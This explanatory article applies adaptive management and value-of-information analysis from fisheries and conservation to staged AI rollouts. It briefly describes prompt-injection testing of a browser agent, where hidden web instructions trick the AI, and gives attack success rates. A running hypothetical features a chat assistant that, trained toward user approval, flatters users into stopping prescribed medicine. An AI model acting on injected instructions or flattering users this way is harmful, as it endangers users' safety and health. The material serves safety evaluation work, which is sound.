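# Testing rival safety hypotheses in parallel during staged AI rollouts

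## What staged rollouts and adaptive management are

In a staged rollout, a company releases a product to successively larger or less restricted groups of people, with a chance to stop between stages. Software companies have long worked this way, and AI companies now do the same with many models and features. Adaptive management, which comes from the management of fisheries, wildlife and water, means managing a poorly understood system so that each decision also yields evidence for the next.

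Both practices are based on the premise that nobody can foresee everything a change will do. Staged rollouts are usually meant to catch faults before they reach everyone. Adaptive managers have sometimes also tried to test explanations of how a system works. They wrote down several and chose actions whose results would favour one over the others.

### How a staged rollout proceeds

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic pattern of a staged AI rollout. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and opens it first to a small, selected set of customers. If a problem appears, it can harm fewer people, and the developer can update or withdraw every running copy with little disruption.

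The browser extension Claude for Chrome, which lets Anthropic's AI model click buttons and fill in forms for a user, went through a typical staged rollout. Anthropic's staff first used early versions for calendars, emails and expense reports. In August 2025, the company opened a trial for 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which it announced in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. All Max subscribers got access on 24 November, according to VOI's *Anthropic Officially Brings Claude to Chrome to All Paying Users* (2025). The extension reached everyone on a paid plan on 18 December, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025).

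The main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to trick the AI into harmful actions. Before the trial, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. (A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a deployed model, such as a classifier that blocks requests, a usage limit or an identity check.) The company wanted real users because in-house tests could not reproduce the sites people visit or the attacks criminals keep inventing. It also asked for testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, a sensible precaution that made the first thousand users less representative of the people who came later.

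Stages can be short. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, and released them broadly on 9 July. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company wanted to learn in between whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. OpenAI planned to rely on feedback from partners and on outside experts who would keep attacking the safeguards.

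A company can also stage a release by model size or form of access instead of by audience. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, and studied possible harms between releases. Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering a hosted version before the downloadable one. But a developer can stop between stages only while it controls the copies of the model, and the Stable Diffusion files leaked after 12 days.

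Within those limits, staged rollouts do catch problems. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had found unwanted behaviour during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI said its earlier tests had missed this behaviour and that it had paused access while it strengthened the safeguards.

### Watching for faults and testing for causes

Detecting a problem is easier than finding its cause. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference, drawing on the authors' experience at Microsoft. In a traditional rollout, a new version passes through "rings" of users. The first one or two rings are usually employees, the next few are outside volunteers, and the last is everyone. At each ring, the team reads users' comments and watches measures such as the crash rate. If crashes jump after the new version arrives, the team holds it back.

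This is a crude before-and-after comparison. Crash rates and loading times vary with the day of the week, holidays and other factors, so the method can reliably detect only large changes, of perhaps 10% or more. The volunteers are also early adopters, developers and system administrators, so a fault that mostly affects other kinds of users may go unnoticed in their ring.

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to two or more versions of the product and runs the versions at the same time. A holiday or a competitor's launch then affects every group alike. The groups should differ systematically only in the version they received, and statistical tests can show whether a difference between them is too large to be chance. Xia and colleagues write that A/B tests can often detect changes of less than 1%. The method is risky because, to learn about users in general, the company has to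 try an unfinished version on a random sample of them, including people who never volunteered for one.

Companies use the word "rollout" for more than one method. Spotify's *What is a Rollout?* gives the goal as "safe release, not measurement", and adds that the company rolls back 42% of its more than 10,000 experiments a year after its monitoring detects a deterioration. Yet Spotify also assigns users at random in its rollouts and then raises the share who receive the change. By contrast, a preview for trusted partners gives the new version to people the company picked, and has no comparison group unless the company creates one.

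### Safety hypotheses and confounding

A safety hypothesis is a proposed explanation of what causes or prevents a harm. Suppose a company releases a new version of its chat assistant, and reports come in that it is encouraging people to stop taking prescribed medicine. One employee blames the training, because the developers rewarded answers that users rated highly, and people rate agreement highly. Another blames the memory feature, which carries notes from one conversation into the next, so that a doubt about a drug in March becomes a settled conviction by May. A third thinks the product has barely changed but its users have, because people who already distrust doctors have started using it.

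These hypotheses are rivals in a practical sense because each implies a different remedy: retraining for the first, limits on memory for the second, and help aimed at particular users for the third. Choosing the wrong one wastes time, and people may be hurt in the meantime.

Suppose the new version went first to volunteers on the most expensive plan. They received a newly trained model, and their plan included the memory feature, which the old version lacked. They were also heavy users with strong opinions about their health. If harmful advice was more common among them than among everyone else, the model, the memory feature or the users themselves could explain the difference equally well. Statisticians call this confounding, because the possible causes vary together and the data cannot show which of them caused the difference.

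An A/B test would remove part of the confusion by splitting the volunteers at random between the old version and the new one. Both groups would then contain the same sort of people, so a difference between them must come from the product. But the new version combines new training with memory, so the test could show that it does harm without showing which of the two changes is responsible. To separate their effects, the company would have to assign the new training and memory separately.

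### Where adaptive management came from

Resource managers faced the same problem on a larger scale. They could not study a whole ocean in a laboratory, and each new fishing rule coincided with changes in weather, prey and markets. In the 1970s the ecologist C. S. Holling and the fisheries scientists Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn developed the idea that managers should treat their own decisions as a source of evidence. Holling edited an early book on the approach, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, in 1978.

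The term later came to be used more broadly than they intended. In *Adaptive Management*, a technical guide for the US Department of the Interior, Williams, Szaro and Shapiro (2009) complain that many managers believe they are practising it if they monitor their activities and occasionally change them. Their own definition requires managers to set out alternative actions, predict the outcome of each, carry out one or more, monitor what happens, and use the results to revise both their understanding and their next decision. A company that releases a model, watches a dashboard and reverts the release if a metric gets worse is monitoring and changing what it does, but it may not have predicted any outcomes.

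Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, distinguish three ways managers can learn. In trial and error, managers start with more or less haphazard choices and keep whatever seems to work. In passive adaptive management, they build a single best model of the system from existing data, act as if it were correct, and update it as new data arrive. In active adaptive management, they consider several models and choose a policy that balances good results now against the long-term value of finding out which model is right. Decision theorists know how to calculate that value.

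Walters and Holling explain why the passive approach fails, using the example of the Florida Everglades, where wading birds had declined drastically. In 1985 managers adopted a plan to release water into the national park in a more natural seasonal pattern, on the hypothesis that the birds needed one. There were at least two other possible explanations. Some of the birds might have moved their nesting to the Carolinas, or they might have depended on marshes at the edge of the system, mostly outside the area that the plan affected. If either was true, the birds would not recover, and the managers could not learn why from their monitoring, because they had designed it around a single explanation.

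Passive management can also hide a mistake indefinitely. Suppose the company with the chat assistant decides that its users are the problem, and leaves the training and the memory feature alone. Harmful advice continues at the same rate, as the company expected. But the other two explanations also predict this for an unchanged product, so the company could collect data for years without learning that it was wrong.

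Working in stages does not solve this by itself, as Canada's salmon programme showed. The government started the $300 million programme in 1974 and billed it as experimental, with ten years of pilot studies before the best methods were widely used. But most of the early money went into large hatcheries. The young fish survived well at first, but survival then collapsed at several hatcheries. Programme biologists blamed warm water in the North Pacific. Critics replied that wild salmon in the same ocean had shown no consistent decline. The biologists answered that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warmth, perhaps because they carried more disease.

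According to Walters and Holling, the only way to refute that answer was to start more hatcheries in later years and see whether each went through the same rise and fall, which would take about 25 years. They therefore recommend staggering the start of a treatment across many sites, which they call a "staircase" design. A staged AI rollout already staggers its starts, over weeks instead of decades, but it usually lacks comparable groups at each step.

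### A horse race between hypotheses

Disputes like the one over the salmon tend to become what Walters and Holling call a "battle of the models", in which each camp defends its own account and the status quo usually continues. The alternative is to use several hypotheses to predict the same events in advance, then raise or lower credence in each according to how accurate its predictions were. Fisheries scientists in Australia and managers of duck hunting in North America have done this.

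For the chat assistant, the company could create four rollout arms. An arm is a group of users who receive one version of a model or its safeguards while other groups receive different versions. The company would randomly assign users to either the old or the new model, with memory switched on or off. If training is the cause, harmful advice should be more common with the new model, whether memory is on or off. If memory is the cause, harmful advice should be more common with memory on, whichever model is running. If the users are the cause, harmful advice should be about equally common in all four arms.

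Each hypothesis carries a model weight, the probability that the company currently gives it. (The phrase has nothing to do with the "weights" inside an AI model, which are the numbers it learns in training.) The updating follows Bayes' theorem:

new weight = old weight × probability of the result under that hypothesis ÷ overall probability of the result

Suppose each of the three hypotheses starts with a weight of one third, and the trial finds that harmful advice is much more common in the two arms with memory on. Suppose also that this result had a probability of 80% under the memory hypothesis and 10% under each of the other two. Its overall probability is the average of the three, 33.3%. The weight on the memory hypothesis rises to 0.333 × 0.8 ÷ 0.333, or 80%, and the other two fall to 10% each. If the result had been equally probable under all three hypotheses, the weights would not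 have changed, however many users took part.

Researchers have to record each hypothesis's predictions before they see the results. The salmon biologists proposed that their hatchery fish were especially sensitive to warmth after the critics had pointed to the wild fish, and no evidence can count against an explanation that people revise to fit each new fact. The weights also measure only how well each hypothesis does relative to the others on the list. If the real cause is a fourth one that nobody listed, one of the three may still gain the most weight because its predictions are the least wrong.

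Part of what a company needs to test rival safety hypotheses during a staged rollout already exists. Xia and colleagues describe a hybrid they call a controlled rollout, which runs a randomized experiment inside every ring. This gives the company a fair comparison at each stage and still lets it stop. A result from a ring of volunteers shows cause and effect among those volunteers, though it may not hold for the general public. Microsoft built the method to learn whether a new version makes the product better or worse, which a team can do without writing down why a harm occurs. A company would therefore have to add to the method to test rival explanations of a harm.

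## The theory of when learning is worth its cost

To experiment during a rollout, a company has to delay the full release, pay people to analyse the results, and leave some users with the worse version until the trial ends. In decision theory, the only benefit to weigh against these drawbacks is that the company makes better decisions afterwards. On this account, a trial that could not change any decision is worth nothing, even if its results are interesting.

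### Putting a number on an answer

Take the chat assistant that encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicine. Suppose the company has ruled out its users as the cause and considers the new training and the memory feature equally likely. It can retrain the model or limit the memory. Each remedy's score in the table is the harm it would prevent minus its cost.

| | Training is the cause | Memory is the cause | Average |
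|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Limit the memory | 4 | 8 | 6 |

With no further evidence, either remedy is worth 6. If the company knew the cause, it would retrain in one case and limit memory in the other, and would get 10 or 8 with equal probability, an average of 9. Perfect information therefore adds 3. Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015), in *When do we need more data?*, give the general formula, which in words is:

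value of perfect information = average, over the hypotheses, of the best action's value under each − the highest average value of any single action

The two terms differ only in when the company chooses. In the first it chooses after learning which hypothesis is true, and in the second it chooses before.

Real trials are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one identifies the right cause 80% of the time. If it points to training, the probability of the training hypothesis rises from 50% to 80% by Bayes' theorem, and retraining is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. If it points to memory, limiting the memory is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.2. The two results are equally likely, so the trial raises the expected value from 6 to 7.8. It is worth running only if its cost, including any harm to the people in it, is less than 1.8.

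Few managers calculate whether learning is worth its cost. In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, Doremus complains that policymakers routinely endorse adaptive management, and often require it, without asking whether the likely gains justify the extra expense. She wants a formal analysis of that question before anyone starts.

### Questions that are not worth answering

The same trial would be worthless to a company that was already 90% sure that training was the cause. A result pointing to memory would lower its confidence to about 69%, and the company would still retrain. In this example, a trial with 80% accuracy can change the decision only if the company starts out between 20% and 80% sure that training was the cause.

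Canessa and colleagues found a similar range in a wildlife example. Managers are considering moving 50 threatened frogs to a new site that may harbour a lethal fungus. After ten years they would have 135 frogs in all if they move them and the site is clean, 55 if they move them and it is infected, and 100 if they move none. At even odds of infection, perfect information is worth 17.5 frogs. A laboratory test that detects the fungus 73% of the time, with a 6% false alarm rate, is worth 10.4. But the test is worth nothing if the managers already put the chance of infection above 74% or below 6%.

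Finding out which hypothesis is true also has no value for a decision when the same action is best under all of them. Suppose one engineer thinks the assistant learned its bad advice from users' ratings and another thinks it came from anti-medical posts in the training data. If the best response to both is to go back to the old model, the company can do that without knowing who is right. It may still need to know before it trains the next model, so the value of finding out depends on which decisions the company counts.

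In *Why shouldn't I collect more data?*, Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues (2024) simulated random problems with two hypotheses and two actions. In half of them, even perfect information was worth nothing, because one action was at least as good as the other under both hypotheses. They also proved that with two hypotheses and two actions, the value of information can never exceed half the largest gap between the two actions' values under a single hypothesis. In the chat assistant example, that gap is 6 under either hypothesis, so perfect information could have added at most 3. Experimenting would look less attractive in most real choices than in this one, although the value of information tended to rise when Holden and colleagues added more hypotheses and actions.

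### Choosing actions for what they teach

Unlike the separate trials discussed so far, active adaptive management uses the remedies themselves as the trial, so the choice of remedy affects how quickly the weights on the rival hypotheses change. McDonald-Madden, Probert and colleagues (2010), in *Active adaptive conservation of threatened species in the face of uncertainty*, worked out the consequences for the Tasmanian devil, an Australian marsupial in steep decline from an infectious facial cancer.

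Experts disagreed about the disease's latency, the time between infection and visible tumours. If latency is short, managers can stop the spread by removing the animals that look ill. If it is long, many healthy-looking adults are already infected, and managers would have to remove every adult. There was also a slim chance that the disease would not progress, in which case managers should leave the animals alone. A small group of experts estimated how fast a local population would grow in each case. An estimate of 1.05 means growth of 5% a year.

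| | Disease will not progress | Short latency | Long latency | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1% | 60% | 39% | |
| Remove no animals | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.903 |
| Remove visibly diseased animals | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.012 |
| Remove all adults | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.010 |

Removing the visibly diseased animals is the best choice on average, by a small margin. Perfect information would raise expected growth from 1.012 to 1.036, a gain of 0.024. Nearly all of that gain comes from the possibility that latency is long, in which case managers should switch to removing every adult (0.39 × 0.06 = 0.023). Learning whether the disease will progress would add almost nothing, because the experts were already nearly certain that it would.

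The table also shows how much managers can learn from each action. If they remove all adults, every hypothesis predicts the same growth, so no result can change the weights. If they remove no animals, they can learn whether the disease will progress but nothing about its latency. They can distinguish all three hypotheses only by removing just the visibly diseased animals.

Growth also varies by chance from year to year, with a standard deviation the experts put at 0.1. Suppose managers remove the diseased animals and the population shrinks by 5%. The long-latency hypothesis predicted this, but it could easily have happened under short latency too. By Bayes' theorem, the weight on long latency rises from 39% to about 52%. If only one year of management remained, removing every adult would now be the better choice.

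If one arm of an AI rollout blocked every medical question, harmful medical advice would stop no matter what had caused it. That arm would protect its users but reveal nothing about the cause.

Finding the best sequence of actions is difficult, because each year's choice affects both the population and what managers will know the next year. McDonald-Madden and colleagues used dynamic programming, which solves the problem backwards. In the last of the 20 years, knowledge has no further use, so for every possible set of weights the computer picks the action with the highest expected growth. For the year before, it considers each action, each growth rate that might follow and the weights that managers would then hold, and looks up how well they could do in the final year with those weights. It repeats this step back to the first year. At every step the rule is:

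value of the current weights = highest value, over the actions, of (expected result this year + expected value of next year's weights)

Active management adds the last term. A manager who ignored it would always choose the action that looked best for the current year.

With 20 years left to manage a threatened species, removing every adult is the best first step only if managers are already very confident that the disease has a long latency. Doing nothing can be the best first step if they give more than about 20% weight to the hypothesis that the disease will not progress, and little weight to short latency. The population would then either boom or shrink, so managers would soon know whether the disease was progressing. This works less well when population growth varies more by chance.

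At the experts' actual weights, however, the action with the best expected growth was also the most informative, so a passive manager would have started with the same action. The calculation is worth doing when the action that looks safest is also the least informative.

The study's simulations also show why it helps to work at several sites at once. In cases where the disease would not progress, managers needed about 13 years to become 70% sure of this with one site, and about seven years with two. When managers were close to switching from one action to another, the best plan was often to use a different action at each site, which hedged against error and tested two hypotheses at once. This is the argument for parallel rollout arms, though it relies on the study's assumption that the two sites respond alike and do not affect each other.

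Even with the optimal strategy, in about a quarter of the simulations where latency was truly short, managers at a single site wrongly settled on removing every adult. Nothing they saw afterward could correct them, and the average weight on the true hypothesis never rose above about 79%.

### Nine questions to ask first

In the Interior Department's technical guide, Williams and colleagues list nine yes-or-no questions for deciding whether adaptive management suits a problem. They advise managers to consider another approach if any answer is no. AI rollouts do well on some of the questions and badly on others.

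1. Is there a decision to make? Usually there is. The company has to decide who gets the model, with which safeguards, and whether to go on to the next stage. But if it will launch on a fixed date whatever happens, it has nothing to decide.
2. Can the people with a stake in the outcome take part? Some can. A company can consult its users, but the victim of a fraudster who used the model may never have heard of the product.
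3. Can managers state their objectives explicitly? They can if they are willing to price trade-offs. A stricter filter may stop dangerous answers and also refuse legitimate questions, and the calculation needs a single scale for both. Adaptive management cannot settle a dispute about what the scale should be.
4. Does uncertainty about the effects make the decision hard? Often it does. If everyone agrees that a safeguard works and costs little, the company should simply switch it on.
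5. Can models represent how the system will respond? The guide accepts qualitative models, so "harmful advice will be more common with memory on" is enough to begin with. Putting probabilities on a kind of harm that has never happened is much harder.
6. Can monitoring inform the decision? A company can count harmful answers on its own servers, but it usually cannot see whether a user then stopped taking the medicine. The guide warns that imprecise monitoring can do worse than slow learning down, because it can produce evidence for the wrong action.
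7. Can managers measure progress? They can for common harms. For a rare one, a month without incidents is likely whether the safeguard works or not.
8. Can managers change course? They can do so quickly while the model stays on the company's servers, and hardly at all once people have downloaded it. The evidence also has to arrive before the next decision, and a company may replace a model before a slow harm becomes visible.
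9. Does the process fit the law? The answer varies with the country, the harm and what users have agreed to.

A trial of a common, measurable harm in a hosted model could pass all nine. It would have an advantage over most wildlife projects because the replication, randomization and control groups that the guide recommends are much cheaper on a server than in a forest. Rare catastrophes do badly on the nine because a company can neither predict them precisely nor observe them often enough to learn.

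### When the true explanation is missing

All these calculations assume that one of the hypotheses on the list is true, or close enough. The devils show what can happen otherwise.

Tasmanian managers began removing diseased devils from a peninsula in a 2004 pilot study. The first results looked good. According to Conservation Evidence's *Cull disease-infected animals*, large tumours affected 67% of the devils trapped in the first month of intensive culling and 22% a year later. The number of devils held steady there but fell at a similar site without culling, although nobody had tested the difference statistically. *Evaluation of selective culling of infected individuals* (Lachish, McCallum and colleagues, 2010) made a fuller comparison with an unmanaged site and found that culling had neither slowed the disease nor reduced its effect on the population, and that deaths from culling had replaced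 deaths from cancer.

The experts had expected growth of 1.05 or 0.95 with culling, depending on the latency hypothesis, and 0.90 if the animals were left alone. The trial found no such benefit from culling. Lachish and colleagues suggested that long latency was part of the reason, but they also pointed to a hidden reservoir of disease or a steady arrival of infected animals from elsewhere. The table had no column for either of these explanations.

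Early models of the epidemic predicted that the devils would go extinct. Populations at nine infected sites did fall by an average of 77%, but *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reports that devils survive throughout their range and that the cancer is unlikely to wipe them out. This is partly because the devils and the cancer are evolving in response to each other. Managers would never have discovered this evolution by updating the three weights every year.

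Growing more confident in the least wrong hypothesis can also do damage. Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, showed that free information can be worth less than nothing when the truth is not among the hypotheses. The formula rules this out because a manager can always ignore the information. He simulated a fishery and gave its manager two simplified models of how the fish reproduce. Model 1 made poor forecasts but led to nearly ideal catch limits, while model 2 made good forecasts but led to overfishing. The manager started 99% sure of model 1, compared both models' forecasts with what happened, and switched almost completely to model 2 after a single round of learning. As a result, the fishery lost 58% of the value it would have had under model 1. With 42 models to choose from, the loss was still 32%.

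Model 2's growth curve followed the true curve closely over most of its length, so its forecasts were accurate. But the best catch limit depends mainly on where the curve peaks, and model 1 had the peak in the right place. A manager using model 2 would not have noticed the problem, because the model correctly predicted the poor harvests that its use caused. A company could make the same mistake with a hypothesis that predicted complaint rates very well but was wrong about the one detail that determines which safeguard works best.

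One remedy is to try an action that no model on the list recommends. In the fishery, the manager could cut the quota and let the stock grow to a size at which model 2's forecasts would fail. Managers can also periodically reconsider their list of models, their objectives and their options. In a later guide, Williams and colleagues call combining this review with ordinary updating "double-loop" learning. Boettiger warns that exploring is not always wise, even when it would expose the error. For an AI company, the action that no hypothesis recommends might be to remove a safeguard.

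### When a mistake cannot be undone

The trial of the chat assistant was worth up to 1.8. Suppose one of its arms also carries a small chance of a disaster that would do 500 worth of harm on the same scale. If that chance is above 0.36%, the trial is a bad idea even if it has no other downside. If it is well below, the trial may still be worthwhile. We may not know whether the real chance is above or below 0.36%, and the most direct way to find out is to run the arm.

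Dynamic programming has a related weakness. It values learning for improving later decisions, so its accuracy depends on how well it accounts for events that could prevent those decisions. McDonald-Madden and colleagues chose to maximize growth, and they admit that if learning is slow compared with the risk of extinction, managers could lose the species before learning how to save it. In separate simulations, Boettiger found that managers identified the right model in the first step, but many populations still crashed by chance.

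For these reasons Williams and colleagues advise against adaptive management for decisions that managers can make only once, such as removing a large dam, and urge caution where the worst case would be unacceptable. They do not rule it out for every fragile resource. Managers can set thresholds that stop the experiment before the worst case occurs, and they should also consider the danger of changing nothing. An AI company that refuses to compare safeguards, for example, may keep using a bad one.

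*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) treats irreversibility as central to the problem. In its model, a company can learn about a technology by scaling it up or by waiting at its present scale. Scaling up may irreversibly spread something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects appear only after enough time, however many people use the technology. The memory hypothesis describes one such effect. If a doubt about a drug takes from March to May to harden, a two-week trial will miss the change even with a million users.

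Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period based on the evidence so far. The regulator sets the cap at the scale she would choose herself, given what she knows. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when she cannot tell how the company learns or how far it discounts harm to others. The company in their model knows at least as much as the regulator and is at least as willing to gamble. If it stays below the cap, it has seen bad news or wants to keep its options open, and society also benefits from its caution.

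The proof does not establish how high the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic debate, and they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature because continued scaling has taught people a great deal. A company planning a trial faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It can first judge which arms risk irreversible harm, then use the value of information to choose among the rest.

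## Field experiments that tested rival models of a fishery

In 1985 Australian managers began closing parts of the North West Shelf, an area of shallow tropical sea off Western Australia, to foreign trawlers. Valuable fish had become scarce there. Scientists had several explanations, but they could not tell from the existing data which was right. Keith Sainsbury, a fisheries scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had calculated what it would be worth to find out. *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery* (Sainsbury 1991) gives the calculation and describes what managers did with it.

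### Four explanations for one decline

Japanese trawlers fished part of the shelf from 1959 to 1963, and about half their catch was emperors, a group of valuable food fish. Taiwanese crews followed in 1972, using pairs of boats that dragged a net between them, and by 1974 they were trawling for about 80,000 hours a year. The total weight of fish on the shelf was about the same in 1983 as in 1962, but emperors and snappers had fallen from 40–60% of it to about 10%, while threadfin bream and lizardfish had risen from about 10% to about 25%.

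The Taiwanese fleet had little reason to care, because emperors, snappers and bream sold for similar prices in Taiwan. Australian fishers cared a great deal, because they had started catching emperors and snappers in baited traps in 1984 and could make no money from bream. But the trap fishery was tiny, and the government was earning A$500,000 a year in fees from the trawlers.

Sainsbury built four models of what had happened:

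1. Each group of fish responds only to fishing and to its own numbers. Emperors and snappers reproduce slowly, so trawling ran them down. Bream and lizardfish multiplied because the nets removed older fish that had been eating the young or otherwise holding them back.
2. Emperors and snappers had been suppressing the bream and lizardfish, which multiplied once the trawlers had removed them.
3. Bream and lizardfish suppress emperors and snappers, so the more bream and lizardfish there were, the harder it was for the valuable fish to recover.
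4. The nets tore out sponges, soft corals and other large seabed animals. Emperors and snappers live among these animals, while bream and lizardfish prefer open sand.

The habitat model, number 4, had some direct support. In 1983 researchers fixed a camera to a trawl net and took about 80 photographs on each of 108 tows. Emperors appeared in 2.1% of the pictures that showed large seabed animals and in 0.3% of those that did not. Bream showed the opposite pattern, appearing in 2.2% and 4.7%. Trawlers also brought up far fewer sponges in 1979 than in 1963. But heavy trawling might have reduced both sponges and emperors, without the loss of one causing the decline of the other. Sainsbury was able to fit all four models to the historical record.

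He made two versions of each model to allow for uncertain details, such as whether sponges take six or ten years to grow to 25 centimetres. He had no good reason to prefer any of the eight versions, so he weighted them equally, which gave the habitat model a probability of 25%.

### The one disagreement that mattered

Managers could keep the foreign trawlers or replace them with traps. Sainsbury considered trap fisheries that would take about 10%, 20% or 60% of the emperors and snappers each year. The table gives the value of each policy to Australia in millions of Australian dollars, counting all future income but discounting it by 5% a year. The figures assume that the trap fishery could grow to the planned size. Those for models 3 and 4 are averages of the two versions.

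| | Keep trawling | Traps take 10% | Traps take 20% | Traps take 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | 10.0 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 26.7 |
| 2. Valuable fish suppress the others | 10.0 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 26.7 |
| 3. Other fish suppress the valuable ones | 10.0 | 54.9 | 69.4 | 31.0 |
| 4. Habitat | 10.0 | 39.3 | 72.5 | 142.9 |

Models 1 and 2 have identical rows because they differ only on bream and lizardfish, which traps rarely catch. Model 3 gives different amounts, but the best policy is still a trap fishery that takes 20%, so managers had no reason to pay to tell the first three models apart.

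If the habitat model was right, the shelf could recover and support a far larger trap fishery, because traps leave the sponges in place. The 60% policy becomes the best choice once the probability of the habitat model passes about 33%. That probability started at 25%, so even fairly weak evidence could have changed the decision.

Apart from the ecological uncertainty, nobody knew whether a trap fishery could expand in such a remote and thinly populated region. Australian crews had never tried to fish the area before the foreign fleets came, and a trial of Australian trawling around 1980 had lost money. Sainsbury put the odds of a successful expansion at 50%. If it failed, the traps would keep catching 300 tonnes a year, worth about 6.9 million in total, less than the trawlers paid in fees.

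With this risk included, the 20% policy was worth 35.4 million on average, more than any other policy managers could choose immediately. If they could first have learned which model was right and whether the trap fishery could expand, the average would have been 45.8 million. Sainsbury calls this figure the expected value of perfect information, but under Canessa and colleagues' formula that value is the difference between the two averages, 10.4 million. Sainsbury gives this difference as the most it would have been worth paying for an instant answer. About 8.8 million of it comes from identifying the right model, and 1.6 million from knowing whether trap fishing could expand.

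### Five years on half the shelf

There was no way to identify the right model immediately, so Sainsbury compared slower ways of doing it. For each plan, he assumed one model was true and simulated the survey results that managers might see. He made the surveys noisy, so that a catch could easily be half or double what the true number of fish implied. He then updated the weights on the models by Bayes' theorem, picked the policy that now looked best, and calculated what it would earn under the true model. He repeated this for every model and averaged the results.

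Under the experimental plans, all fishing stopped for the first year or two, and traps then took 20% of the valuable fish. The surveys cost A$300,000 a year.

| Plan | Expected value (A$ million) |
|---|---|
| Keep trawling indefinitely | 9.96 |
| Choose the best policy at once | 35.4 |
| Keep trawling and survey for 5 years, then choose | 35.6 |
| Keep trawling and survey for 10 years, then choose | 29.7 |
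| Experiment on the whole shelf for 5 years, then choose | 37.4 |
| Experiment on half the shelf for 2 years, then choose | 35.9 |
| Experiment on half the shelf for 5 years, then choose | 40.6 |
| Experiment on half the shelf for 20 years, then choose | 38.6 |
| Perfect information at once | 45.8 |

Extra surveys with no change in the fishing were worth little, and Sainsbury calls this plan very uninformative. The sponges could not grow back while trawling continued, so managers would have had little chance to see emperors return with them. They would also have learned nothing about whether a trap fishery could expand.

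His figures suggest that the delay mattered even more. If five years of surveys had identified the right model with certainty, the plan's value would have risen only from 35.6 million to 36.7 million, because the trap fishery would still have started five years late and might still have failed to expand. An experiment was attractive partly because managers could begin a promising policy while still learning about it.

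Experimenting on half the shelf was better than experimenting on all of it, partly because trawlers in the other half went on paying fees. Managers could also compare the two halves. When the whole shelf was under the same rules, choosing the wrong policy through a mistake about the models cost 3.1 million on average. With half the shelf open to trawlers and half reserved for traps, it cost 1.0 million. Like the study of Tasmanian devils, Sainsbury's analysis assumed that the two areas would respond identically and not affect each other.

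Experiments lasting roughly five to 15 years did best. After only two years, managers would have settled on the wrong model so often that they would have gained almost nothing by experimenting. After 20 years they would almost never have chosen wrongly, but they would have given up more for that confidence than it was worth.

### What the managers did

Sainsbury gave his analysis to the state and federal authorities. The state liked the idea of an experiment, but the federal managers were at first content with things as they were. The federal managers eventually agreed, partly for his reasons and partly for others, to close one area to foreign trawling in October 1985 and a second in October 1987, while a third stayed open. These staggered closures were a short version of the "staircase" design that Walters and Holling recommend. CSIRO surveyed the fish and the seabed every year.

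Fish increased in the closed areas, but the closures kept out only foreign boats, and in 1988 Australian trawlers moved in. Sainsbury's analysis had not accounted for this possibility. Trawling had returned to areas that were supposed to show what happened without it. The managers responded by keeping the Australian trawlers out of the western part of the shelf, so that some ground would remain untrawled. They drew on Sainsbury's work, which had shown the benefit of keeping traps and trawls apart.

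An AI company could easily face the same problem. Suppose it removes the memory feature from one arm of a trial, and some users in that arm start pasting notes from old conversations into new ones. The arm would no longer show what happens without memory.

Sainsbury admits that the managers never formally adopted adaptive management. The rules in force in 1987 closely resembled a plan that had done well in his analysis, but his analysis was only one of the reasons for them. The experiment also had just one area for each set of rules, so anything peculiar to one area could look like an effect of its rules.

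The experiment nevertheless seems to have worked. Sainsbury, Punt and Smith (2000) report in *Design of operational management strategies for achieving fishery ecosystem objectives* that by 1991 it had distinguished the hypotheses and earned more than expected. Keesing, Althaus and colleagues (2021) add in *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities* that a 1997 analysis found some increase in both the seabed animals and the fish that live among them. They say this confirmed one of the hypotheses, evidently the one about habitat. Sainsbury helped to write both papers.

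The evidence for the habitat model has to come from how fast and how much the fish recovered, and from whether they recovered in the same places as the seabed animals. A rise in the number of emperors is not enough, because all four models include the fish that the nets kill and so predict that emperors and snappers will increase when trawling stops. The return of the sponges is not enough either, since sponges would presumably grow back whether or not any fish needed them.

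### The shelf in 2017

CSIRO returned in October and November 2017 and sampled 100 sites with the same type of net as in the 1990s surveys, again with a camera mounted on it. By then the foreign trawlers had been gone for more than 25 years. Australian crews still trawled parts of the shelf, but much less heavily than the Taiwanese had.

Keesing and colleagues found that the seabed had largely recovered. In 2017, sponges were about as plentiful as they had been in neighbouring places in 1963, and more plentiful than in the mid-1990s. In the earlier surveys, places that had been trawled more heavily tended to have fewer seabed animals, but by 2017 this pattern had disappeared. A simulation of the region's whole trawling history suggested that the foreign fleet had reduced seabed animals by between 5% and 35%, depending on the type of animal and the assumptions, and that they had since recovered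 to within a few percent of their original numbers. Emperors and snappers had also increased in most of the areas examined.

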